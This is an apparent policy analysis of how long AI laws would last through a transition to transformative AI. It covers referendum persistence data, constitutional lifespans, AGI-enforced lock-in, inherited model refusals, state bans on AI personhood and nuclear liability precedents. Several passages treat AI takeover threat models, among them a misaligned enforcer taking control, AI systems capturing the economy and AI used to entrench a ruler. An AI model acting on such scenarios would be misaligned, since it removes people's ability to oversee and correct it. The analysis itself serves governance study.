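Her private fund is an entry in a database, so Kulveit's conditions apply to it directly. On Assadi's view, AI systems that held shares under the same company law would protect the fund out of self-interest, because a statute that cancelled her shares could be used against theirs. This protection would be strong if AI systems owned property and had very different goals, but much weaker if they were all controlled by a government that needed neither her taxes nor her consent.

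The state pension is more exposed, because a legislature can cut it without touching anybody's property. Governments pay pensions today partly because pensioners vote and because workers expect to become pensioners themselves. The second reason disappears when there are hardly any workers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes this middle position, in which capital stays valuable while society has less incentive to care about people. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings could not support themselves without redistribution. Mowshowitz adds that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, if people still controlled a government able to collect it.

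She could also lose her livelihood even if courts enforced all her rights. Suppose she converts her fund into a fixed income of $30,000 a year, and her rent, food and energy cost $20,000. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. If her costs rose by 10 per cent a year, they would reach about $52,000 after ten years. If the shares had risen with the economy, she would have done better to keep them.

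Open confiscation of her private fund therefore seems the least likely of these losses, at least in the early decades. Rising prices and lawful cuts to the state pension are more likely, and neither requires anyone to disobey a court.

### What AI leaders say they want

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's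 chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

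These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Their leaders have a commercial reason to reassure the public, and Mills reports that some privately fear talk of a handover will feed a political backlash. But none of the four executives publicly defended letting AI govern, so legislators can quote their statements if a company later opposes a law that keeps people in charge.

Castro observes that the dispute is over two questions: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making on their own. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, letting machines do more of this work leads to machines governing people. An AI system drafts a clause, ranks a list of suspects or rejects a benefit claim, and each task seems too small to count as a transfer of power. Leaders who sincerely oppose handing power to machines could still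 bring it about by selling systems that do these tasks well.

### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. A legislature could add measures more directly related to enforcement.

| What to measure | Law is losing its support if | Law is keeping its support if |
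|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Most of it comes from AI companies | Most of it comes from people's work and spending |
| Costly court orders | Governments and AI companies ignore them and suffer no penalty | Governments and AI companies obey them |
| Policing, prosecution and the army | AI systems act without anyone who could refuse | People who can refuse still carry out the orders |
| Human-only rules | Officials approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour | Officials regularly overturn AI decisions |
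| Disputes involving AI systems | AI systems settle them outside the courts people use | People and AI systems use the same courts and contracts |

A government's refusal to obey burdensome court orders would be the clearest sign that enforcement was failing, but it might come only after the government had stopped needing its citizens. Changes in tax revenue and policing should appear earlier, while voters could still respond. The adviser's bill could require the government to publish figures on both every year.

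## Estimating how long a rule passed today would last

Even if governments keep enforcing the law, a later legislature could repeal the adviser's bill within a few years. It's also possible that a similar bill would have passed soon afterwards if this one had failed, in which case passing it mattered less than it seems. An estimate of how long a law makes a difference has to allow for both possibilities. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023) does this for more than 800 US state policies that voters have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900.

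### Narrow wins and narrow losses

When announcing the study, Freitas-Groff pointed out that in 2023 Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. One pair of states is weak evidence, since Oregonians may mind income taxes less. Comparing all the policies that won referendums with all those that lost would have the same weakness, because a policy that 70 per cent of voters support will probably become law sooner or later, even if it loses one referendum.

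Freitas-Groff therefore used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which was usually 50 per cent. A policy that got 50.4 per cent of the vote is about as popular as one that got 49.6 per cent, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. On average, the narrow winners and losers should differ only in whether they became law. If more of the winners are in force decades later, passage is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

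After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, as were just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers, which had passed at a later attempt. Winning the vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being law a century later by about 40 percentage points. Looking only at the winners would have nearly doubled that estimate.

The gap is 100 points on the day of the vote. It shrinks mainly in the first few years and decades, as many of the defeated proposals later pass, and then levels off. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on local votes to conserve land and observed the second attempts directly. Places where a proposal barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

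Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. Because the decline slows down, he thinks passage adds at least 100 years in force on average. Part of that figure is extrapolated, because if the effect has halved by year 50, the first century can add at most 75 years (50 from the first half and 25 from the second). The rest must come from a period with hardly any data. Even so, his estimates are far above the roughly five years that charity evaluators had typically assumed.

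### Why the losers stop trying

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that interest in any policy rises and falls. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest is unusually high. Afterwards interest returns to its ordinary level, and few people will pay for another campaign. Suppose most voters in a state come to dislike a thirty-year-old rule on billboards. They could repeal it, but nobody cares enough to collect the signatures. A rejected policy can stay off the books for the same reason. Stanford IRiSS's profile of the project, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, describes a game-theoretic model based on this idea.

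Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies lasted because voters grew to like whatever they had passed, or because the policies created groups with a stake in defending them, as the wagon rights did with British collieries. Policies he judged important, and those with a large projected effect on state budgets, persisted about as much as the rest, so policies did not last merely because they were too trivial to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often remove such laws.

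Campaigners sometimes hope that one law will lead to the next. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI advocacy group Encode, argued in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that each state AI law raises the standard for later ones. Freitas-Groff found only weak evidence that passing a policy leads to stronger versions of it or to a backlash. But he looked only at later changes to the same policy, so Revanur could still be right that a testing law in one state makes a liability law in another more likely.

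### Does this apply to legislatures?

The adviser's bill would go through a legislature and might pass comfortably. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in US legislation and in referendums abroad, though those samples are much smaller and cover fewer years. In Congress, however, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes.

In a November 2023 comment, Freitas-Groff also reported a simulation of more popular policies. When support was above 55 per cent, the effect of passing one was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway. That would reduce a 40-point effect to 30 points.

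The effect also depends on what a bill's supporters would do if it failed. The 40-point estimate applies to a proposal already on the ballot whose supporters may try again. Freitas-Groff's estimate rises to around 60 points for a successful campaign that nobody would otherwise repeat. AI bills have persistent supporters. After California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models in 2024, he signed a milder one the following year. The lower estimate is therefore the better starting point for the adviser's bill.

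The study has too few votes on any one subject to show whether technology regulation behaves differently. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. He may have missed looser substitutes, such as a measure to shrink the farming sector after voters rejected an animal welfare rule. Vasco Grilo commented that a law may bring smaller benefits in some years than in others, so counting extra years in force overstates its value. Freitas-Groff replied that he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 or so that his results seem to suggest.

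The study's most serious limitation for the adviser is that every policy in it operated under a legal system that kept working. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that someone who expects transformative AI to "upend everything" may need to assume a shorter period.

### Federal programmes and national constitutions

Other records suggest that laws are less secure in their early years. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructures and ends federal programmes, contrary to the usual view that they are almost indestructible. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* gives figures for 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing or ending, including a 1 per cent chance of ending. At those rates, about 90 per cent of programmes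 would survive their first decade (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and about 63 per cent would survive it unchanged (0.955¹⁰ ≈ 0.63). The risk was higher when a later Congress had very different views from the one that created the programme.

Federal programmes became less likely to be ended after about ten years, partly because interest groups and officials had by then built up around them. This seems to contradict Freitas-Groff, who found no sign that policies create their own support. The most likely reason for the difference is that federal programmes pay people, whereas many of the policies in state referendums do not. If the adviser's bill sets up an agency with a budget and staff, the programme figures may be the better guide to its survival. But they do not measure how much difference passage made, because they include no comparison with programmes that Congress rejected.

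Some programmes continue after their legal authority expires. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* counts 457 expired federal programmes and estimates that nearly half a trillion dollars went to expired programmes in a single year.

National constitutions don't last as long as their drafters intend. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find that only half last more than 19 years, that political and social crises endanger them, and that good design can make them much safer. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), also identifies ambitious executives as a principal threat.

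These lifespans give a rough benchmark for how likely a legal order is to survive transformative AI. If the risk were the same every year, a typical constitution would have a 69 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.5^(10/19) ≈ 0.69) and a 30 per cent chance of lasting 33. Someone who gives the legal order a 30 per cent chance of surviving transformative AI is therefore treating the transition as about as dangerous as 33 ordinary years are for a constitution. Ordinary statutes often last longer than constitutions. France, for example, has kept its Civil Code since 1804, with many amendments, while replacing its constitution many times.

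### How many extra years?

Suppose the effect of passing the bill starts at 100 per cent and halves every 50 years. After *t* years, passage has raised the probability that the rule is in force by 2^(−*t*/50). Adding this up over all future years gives the expected number of extra years in force:

50 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 72.1 years

If transformative AI arrives in year 10, the rule's effect will have fallen to 2^(−10/50) ≈ 0.87 by then. Because the effect keeps halving at the same rate, the later years contribute 0.87 × 72.1 ≈ 62.8 to the total, and the first ten years contribute the remaining 9.3. If the legal order survives with probability *s*, and a rule has no effect after its legal order collapses, the expected total is 9.3 + 62.8*s*.

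- With *s* = 0.3: 9.3 + 0.3 × 62.8 ≈ 28 years
- With *s* = 0: about 9 years

The table shows how these results change with the half-life.

| Effect of passage halves every | Legal order certain to collapse in year 10 | 30 per cent chance it survives | Certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 9 | 17 | 36 |
| 50 years | 9 | 28 | 72 |
| 100 years | 10 | 50 | 144 |

The probability that the legal order survives transformative AI matters most. With a 50-year half-life, every ten percentage points add 6.3 years to the rule's expected life, and moving from certain collapse to certain survival multiplies it almost eightfold. The half-life hardly matters if the legal order is going to collapse. The arrival date matters less than survival if there is a fair chance that law continues. With a 30 per cent chance, moving transformative AI from year 5 to year 20 raises the rule's expected life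 only from 25 years to 34. If collapse is certain, the same change raises it from 5 years to 17.

Freitas-Groff's data help estimate only the half-life. Estimating the probability of survival requires judging whether anyone will still enforce the law, and reasonable people could put that probability at 10 per cent or 80 per cent. An adviser who quoted "28 years" without it would be hiding the main source of disagreement.

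The formula also assumes that a surviving rule keeps losing its effect at the old rate. If AI made politics move ten times faster, the years after the transition would contribute a tenth as much, and the total would fall from 28 to about 11. Lock-in would raise the total instead. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that institutions run by AGI preserve whatever rules they find in year 10 for 10,000 years. That possibility alone would add 0.01 × 0.87 × 10,000 ≈ 87 years, more than the original 72. Nobody can estimate such a probability to the nearest percentage point, so the adviser should consider lock-in separately and not add it to the average.

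### Should AI policy last less long than average?

Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they had more news coverage before the vote or directly affected more people, and found hints that they also persisted less when there was more room for negotiation. AI policy gets a great deal of attention, and legislators can easily bargain over it by raising a computing threshold, lowering a fine or postponing a deadline. In 2025, for example, Colorado's legislature delayed its AI Act from February to June 2026 amid fierce lobbying, according to Tech Policy Press.

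A half-life shorter than 50 years is therefore reasonable for AI policy, but it probably shouldn't be drastically shorter, since Freitas-Groff describes the influence of attention as "not a hugely dramatic effect". Cutting the half-life to 25 years would reduce the estimate from 28 extra years to 17. The adviser would still be choosing a rule that could make a difference well after transformative AI arrived.

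A bill could be likely to survive even if the effect of passing it had a short half-life. Suppose that after thirty years, 80 of every 100 narrowly passed AI bills are in force, and 60 of every 100 narrowly rejected ones have since passed in some form. Passing a bill would then raise its chance of being law by only 20 percentage points, but a bill that passed would still have an 80 per cent chance. So the adviser could be right both to think that defeat this year would only postpone regulation and to worry that a badly written bill would last for decades. Freitas-Groff counts any version of a policy as the same policy, so we cannot tell from his figures how much the original wording matters.

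Attention also varies within a bill. Companies and journalists will argue for years over the size of the fine for skipping a safety test, but few people will look again at a definition of "developer" in an appendix. If policies last because attention fades, obscure clauses should outlast famous ones, even within a well-known law. Freitas-Groff did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to check the definitions at least as carefully as the penalties.

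## The argument that early rules set the starting conditions

A rule may still matter after its legal order collapses, contrary to what the estimate of 28 extra years assumed. Suppose a legislature lets only one company train the most capable AI models, because one company is easier to inspect, and repeals the restriction six years later. If transformative AI arrived in year five, the company may already be so powerful that repeal makes no difference. The law would then have helped to set the starting conditions, meaning the laws, institutions, ownership and AI behaviour in place when transformative AI arrives.

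The general argument runs as follows:

1. The rules in force when transformative AI arrives influence who holds power, how AI systems behave and which institutions exist.
2. Transformative AI makes those features much easier to preserve.
3. Somebody powerful will want to preserve them.
4. So an early rule can matter long after its text is obsolete.

Rules differ in how much influence they have, so it is best to check this for particular kinds of law. *AGI and Lock-in* examines in detail whether AI would make things easier to preserve, which is mostly a technical question.

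### How AI could keep a constitution in force

Governments have changed in the past because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers joined a rebellion. An AGI-enforced institution, which relies on AI systems built to interpret and enforce its rules, would be less exposed to all of these.

The founders would start by training an AI to understand their constitution. A written text cannot settle questions that its authors never considered, but an AI could discuss thousands of hard cases with the founders and later judge new ones as they would have. The founders would also have to align the AI so that its goal was to enforce the constitution. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is easier than aligning AI in general, because human-level ability would be enough and a government that had banned rival systems could use slow and expensive methods.

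Next, the founders would give the AI the means of enforcement. The AI might run the government itself, or the founders might build every military and police system to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. A coup usually needs soldiers willing to change sides, and this army would have none. The same systems would watch for anyone building a rival force. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price was falling, so a rich enough government could eventually assign an AI to watch each citizen.

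The founders would then store copies of the AI in many places. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance of corrupting a particular piece of data in a given year, and three copies vote on what the data should be. The wrong version wins only if at least two copies fail in the same year:

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹², or three in a trillion

This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they have to be far enough apart that one earthquake cannot destroy them all.

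An AI has to learn in order to do its job, and its goals may change as it learns, so even perfect copies can drift. The founders would therefore keep the original AI unchanged and start fresh copies of it whenever a difficult case came up. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, compares this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The founders could give several copies the same arguments in different orders. If the verdicts differed, something irrelevant was affecting them. Other AI systems would regularly test the ones doing everyday work and reset them to an earlier state.

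If an argument kept causing the copies to disagree, the institution could stop its systems from considering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Even a constitution that made no sense could then survive, because nobody would be allowed to discover its flaws.

### Treaties that armies cannot break

Two states could similarly bind each other by building their military and police systems to uphold a treaty and letting each other check this. States sometimes fight because neither can trust the other to keep a promise after the balance of power changes. Armies unable to break the promise would remove that reason for war, so both states might be glad to sign.

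Checking compliance with the treaty would be the hard part. Inspectors would need much better methods of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and they would have to find every system. A state could show them 10,000 loyal drones and still break the treaty with 1,000 others hidden in a warehouse.

### Where the mechanism could fail

If alignment failed, the founders would have built an enforcer with goals of its own. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that society would probably not return to ordinary politics. Misaligned AI systems might end up in control instead, and the old constitution would be gone.

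Even a well-aligned system could drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but concede they cannot rule out every source of drift. An AI might behave badly only in situations its testers cannot simulate. Testing is also less reliable if the AI is more capable than the systems testing it.

Their case is strongest for an institution with uncontested military and economic power, because a rival could otherwise destroy the enforcer. Even with that power, they are unsure about cybersecurity, since an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might bring down a highly centralised one. Some constitutions would also contain conflicting requirements. If one requires the AI both to keep it in force and to give citizens what they want, the AI can't do both when citizens want to replace it.

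These problems are serious for an institution meant to last a million years, but less so for a law, because a rule that AI enforced faithfully for only two centuries would still outlast most constitutions. However, founders may choose to preserve the procedure for making laws and leave the laws open to change. If an AI protected democratic voting from being changed by anything except a democratic vote, ordinary statutes would be about as easy to repeal as they are now.

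### Do effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of anything short of human extinction disappear over time, because so many later events intervene. History gives this some support. For example, hardly anyone could say how today's world would differ if a Babylonian king had set a different tax on barley.

MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence of future change because its causes may end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but comes to rest in one slot. Death has always removed rulers, but digital minds would not age. Values have also changed because children never copy their parents' exactly, whereas people could choose the values of the AI systems that succeeded them. New inventions would also disrupt society less often as fewer remained to be made.

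He also questions the exception for extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. If both probabilities are 50 per cent, the chance that nobody replaces us is only 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and judging whether that is good requires the same kind of long-range prediction that is impossible according to the objection.

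This is a good answer to the claim that all early effects must eventually fade. It is much weaker support for the claim that a particular law's effects will last, because they have to survive until the tools for preserving them exist. MacAskill addresses this difficulty with the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty more. At each stage it only needs to be able to reach the next one, not to hold power for ever.

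Suppose each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Ten stages last 10,230 years in total, and the government has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of surviving them all. It will still fall eventually if the risk stays at 10 per cent. If the risk instead halves at each stage, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81 per cent. A government can therefore stay in control for a very long time even if the risk does not shrink, but permanent lock-in requires the risk to keep shrinking.

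A modest law could start such a sequence. For example, a statute might let a president postpone elections for one year during an AI emergency. The president could use that year to replace police officers with loyal AI systems, which would make the next postponement easier.

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) proposes using the same process for a good purpose. The leading country might pause AI development for a month, then decide it needs another. A world convention might write a constitution that lasts one year, then renegotiate it. The commenter Jacob Watts objected that a series of increasingly long-lasting constitutions looks like gradual lock-in too. The proposal differs from gradual lock-in if the people bound by each constitution can still reject the next one.

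### Would anyone want to preserve the rules?

Rulers have often tried to make their regimes or beliefs last. Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity punished people for staying away from Anglican services, and the Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich. Much longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to plan further ahead. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that AI could cause so much upheaval within a few years that people might want a more stable society just to survive their natural lifespans. A government that built strong enforcement for this purpose could later extend it with little extra effort.

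This makes some attempt at preservation likely, but leaves open what the rulers would preserve. They might keep an old rule, or use the new tools to enforce one they had just invented. MacAskill gives the example of the US Founding Fathers, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds its AI institutions on those values, the Founders will have influenced the very long run. This could happen, but the example is selective, since the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, lasted only eight years.

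Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, gives an over one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will start within ten years. If he is right about the timing, laws passed this decade could easily still be in force when it starts, but they would influence the outcome only if they changed something that the eventual winners kept.

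### Content rules and how models answer

Some laws already affect what AI models tell people. China's 2023 rules require the output of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Jedlička cites tests by Naseh and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, as one would expect under such rules. Companies in China have other reasons to avoid offending the government, so the refusals do not show how much the 2023 rules contributed. They are still reasonable evidence that a political system can influence how a model behaves.

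Jedlička suggests that such marks, which he calls "foundational imprints", may pass to later models because developers often train new models partly on the answers of older ones. A model might then inherit a refusal even if its developer had never heard of the original rule. Jedlička offers no measurements of how often this happens.

Developers can also remove an imprint. In February 2025, about a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model for download, the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer the questions R1 avoided. But outsiders cannot retrain a model that its developer keeps private, and an AGI-enforced institution might forbid retraining altogether.

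The imprint would do most damage if officials relied on the model for advice. Suppose a convention writing a new constitution asks the model how other countries have restrained their secret police. If the model leaves out the worst abuses, the delegates may write weaker safeguards without knowing that anything is missing. The content rule could then influence the constitution even if the government had repealed the rule years earlier.

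A good rule could spread the same way. A model trained to refuse help with making pathogens might pass that refusal on to its successors. Companies can also create imprints without any law. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, presented Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot. A legislature that doesn't act therefore leaves the choice to developers.

### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states between 2022 and September 2026, four of which became law. The table covers the best-documented states, including Kentucky. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported a new proposal there later that month.

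| State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law passed in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law passed in 2023 |
| Utah | Law passed in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law passed by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but apparently did not become law |
| Ohio | Bill introduced; state unlikely to pass AI regulation this year |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington, Wisconsin | Bills introduced |
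| Kentucky | Bill proposed in September 2026 |

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports the Oklahoma vote. In June, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (HPPR, 2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, and a state lawmaker said he might bring back some of his other ideas. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) is the source of the Ohio forecast.

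Idaho's law against AI personhood shows how an early rule can apply to a technology that lawmakers hardly considered. Its sponsor introduced it before the release of ChatGPT, and the debate was mostly about whether rivers and animals could have rights. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that the Idaho and Utah statutes stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems as persons. Newer bills go further. Missouri's *HB 1769* would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, according to the state House of Representatives' summary.

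Some sponsors were thinking about the long term. According to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, the North Dakota sponsor defended his bill by warning about what might happen in 10 to 20 years. An Ohio sponsor told reporters that AI systems would "forever and always be non-sentient".

For now, the laws banning AI personhood change very little, because AI systems have no legal personhood. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting it. If there was only a 2 per cent chance that a state's judges would have done so before transformative AI arrived, the ban lowers the chance that AI systems have personhood at that starting point by at most two percentage points.

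Such laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. But somebody has to campaign for repeal, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 summary of research on the bills, found virtually no organised opposition. It also found that many of the bills share nearly identical text, so a drafting mistake in one state can spread to others, each of which would have to correct it separately.

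A ban could be a good or a bad starting condition. If Salib and Goldstein are right that contract and property rights would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, the four states have ruled out a useful safeguard. If AI systems would use those rights to gain control of the economy, the ban is a protection, though it may be incomplete. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether an AI system can run a corporation. If it can, the corporation could own property that the AI system is barred from owning.

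Narrower laws would prevent some of the worst outcomes while leaving more options open. A company could copy an AI system a million times, so giving each copy a vote could let that company decide an election. A ban on AI voting would prevent this and still leave open whether an AI system may ever sign a contract. Declaring that AI can't be conscious is harder to justify, because experts disagree and a state legislature can't settle the question by voting. If the declaration turned out to be wrong, the law would have denied protection to a very large number of beings just as people were building them.

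### Who may own or command the most capable systems

Rules on ownership and command could have larger effects, because they help determine who makes the later rules. If a licensing law delays one of two equally advanced developers by three months, how much the delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

| Capability doubles every | The other developer's lead after three months |
|---|---|
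| Year | 1.2 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

At today's pace, a three-month review would be a minor delay, and legislators might regard it as one when they pass the law. During an intelligence explosion, the same delay could decide which company or country came out ahead. The last row is an extreme case, since real progress might slow down or spread to competitors, but it shows why a rule can become more important after legislators have stopped thinking about it.

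MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. He thinks the worst outcome would be a global dictator, who would face no competition and need never listen to an opposing argument. A law meant to prevent that outcome could also make it more likely. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that a government that hastily nationalised AI development for security reasons could entrench a concentration of power. Splitting development among many companies is also dangerous, because they may race and neglect safety.

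Who controls an AI system can matter more than who owns it. A private company may own a model that follows a minister's orders, or a government may own one that only its developer knows how to control. Developers already train models to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. A law could require government systems to obey the constitution over the president, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose, or it could put one official in charge of every system during an emergency. The legislature could later repeal the emergency law, but the repeal would achieve nothing if the official controlled all the systems that could enforce it.

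Property rules for space are an extreme case. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to capture, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

These examples are arguments about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a transition to transformative AI. The evidence that ownership rules have an effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that content rules do, although ownership rules could have a much larger one.

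### Will stronger actors rewrite everything?

The main counter-argument is that later, stronger actors will replace whatever today's legislators write. Leicht thinks workable rules for superintelligence will become possible only after human-level AI is in wide use, because until then lawmakers will know too little about the technology and too few voters will care. He recommends preparing for job losses, sharing access to AI more widely and helping governments understand it, so that lawmakers are better placed to decide later.

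Leicht's argument assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, which would give lawmakers time to repeal many bad rules. If the gap is only a few months, the rules already in force are much more likely to be the ones that matter. Even Leicht accepts that botched regulation or censorship in the initial training of advanced systems could have lasting effects.

Jedlička gives another reason to doubt that early rules will persist. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and will probably continue to, so a law that survived in one of them could have little influence elsewhere. A reader of Forethought's summary similarly objected that AI institutions with conflicting values might compete and evolve forever, with none locked in. MacAskill's paper considers rival powers and argues that they could coexist stably if defence were much easier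 than attack, but nobody knows whether it would be.

The counter-argument is very persuasive about the text of early laws. A superintelligent AI, or a government advised by one, would have no reason to keep a reporting deadline from 2026. The counter-argument is less persuasive about ownership and AI behaviour, because early rules may help decide who the stronger actors are and what they want. For example, a company that became dominant because of a licensing law may write the next law. And if a content rule has shaped the AI that advises a government, the rewritten law may leave out the same things the AI does.

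An early rule is still unlikely to have such an influence. Suppose transformative AI arrives ten years after the adviser's bill passes, and its passage still raises the chance that the rule is in force by 87 percentage points. Suppose also that a rule in force has a 10 per cent chance of changing who controls AI or how it behaves, and that any such change has a 10 per cent chance of lasting for centuries. The chance that passing the bill has a lasting effect is then 0.87 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.9 per cent.

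That effect could be good or bad. The bill's safety tests may prevent a disaster, but if only three companies can afford them, the tests may also leave those three in control when transformative AI arrives. The adviser should therefore find out who could afford to comply before recommending the bill.

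## What earlier technologies show about regulating early or late

Lawmakers have often regulated a technology before knowing what it would become, and some of those rules are now old enough to judge. In the eight cases below, five sets of rules lasted long after conditions had changed, two adapted as knowledge improved, and one, on leaded petrol, came roughly fifty years after the first deaths. The important facts in each case are what lawmakers knew, what the rule locked in, who came to depend on it, how long it lasted, what changed it and what harm the delay caused.

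### A ten-year cap on nuclear liability

In 1957 the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers had no accident record on which to base premiums. A government study that March, known as WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

Congress responded in September with the Price-Anderson Act. *Is Nuclear “Safe”?* (Bradley, 2024) gives the original amounts as $60 million per plant plus a government guarantee of up to $500 million. This capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the damage in the study's worst case. Lawmakers knew that the cap might leave victims unpaid, and accepted that risk to get the industry started.

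They also meant the arrangement to be temporary. The original authority lasted ten years, until August 1967, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. Congress extended it by ten years in 1965 and again in 1975, by 15 years in 1988 and, after a short stopgap, by 20 years in 2005. In 2024 it moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, so a measure first passed for ten years is now due to last 108, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The latest renewal was part of a large spending law, and Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress held no hearing on it.

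The expiry date put little pressure on Congress to reconsider. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the authority that expires covers newly licensed reactors, and reactors that already have coverage keep it. Letting the authority lapse would therefore have hurt companies that wanted to build reactors without helping people who lived near existing ones. Those companies had a strong reason to lobby for renewal, and hardly anyone had an equally strong reason to oppose it.

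The cap did grow. Congress replaced the government guarantee with a pool that reactor owners pay into, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1957, so this is almost three times the original amount in real terms. Insurers paid only about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and no American accident has come close to the cap. But Japan does not cap its operators' liability, and compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster there has exceeded 10 trillion yen, about four times the American pool.

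The cap's real cost therefore depends on an accident that has not happened. If the adviser's bill includes a similar cap to help AI developers get insurance, the adviser should assume the cap will be permanent, even if the bill sets an expiry date.

### How light water got ahead

Most power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to its early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted compact reactors for submarines. By the time rival designs were ready, light water had a long head start, even though many engineers considered it inferior. This closely matches Arthur's model, except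 that the early lead came from a military customer rather than from chance.

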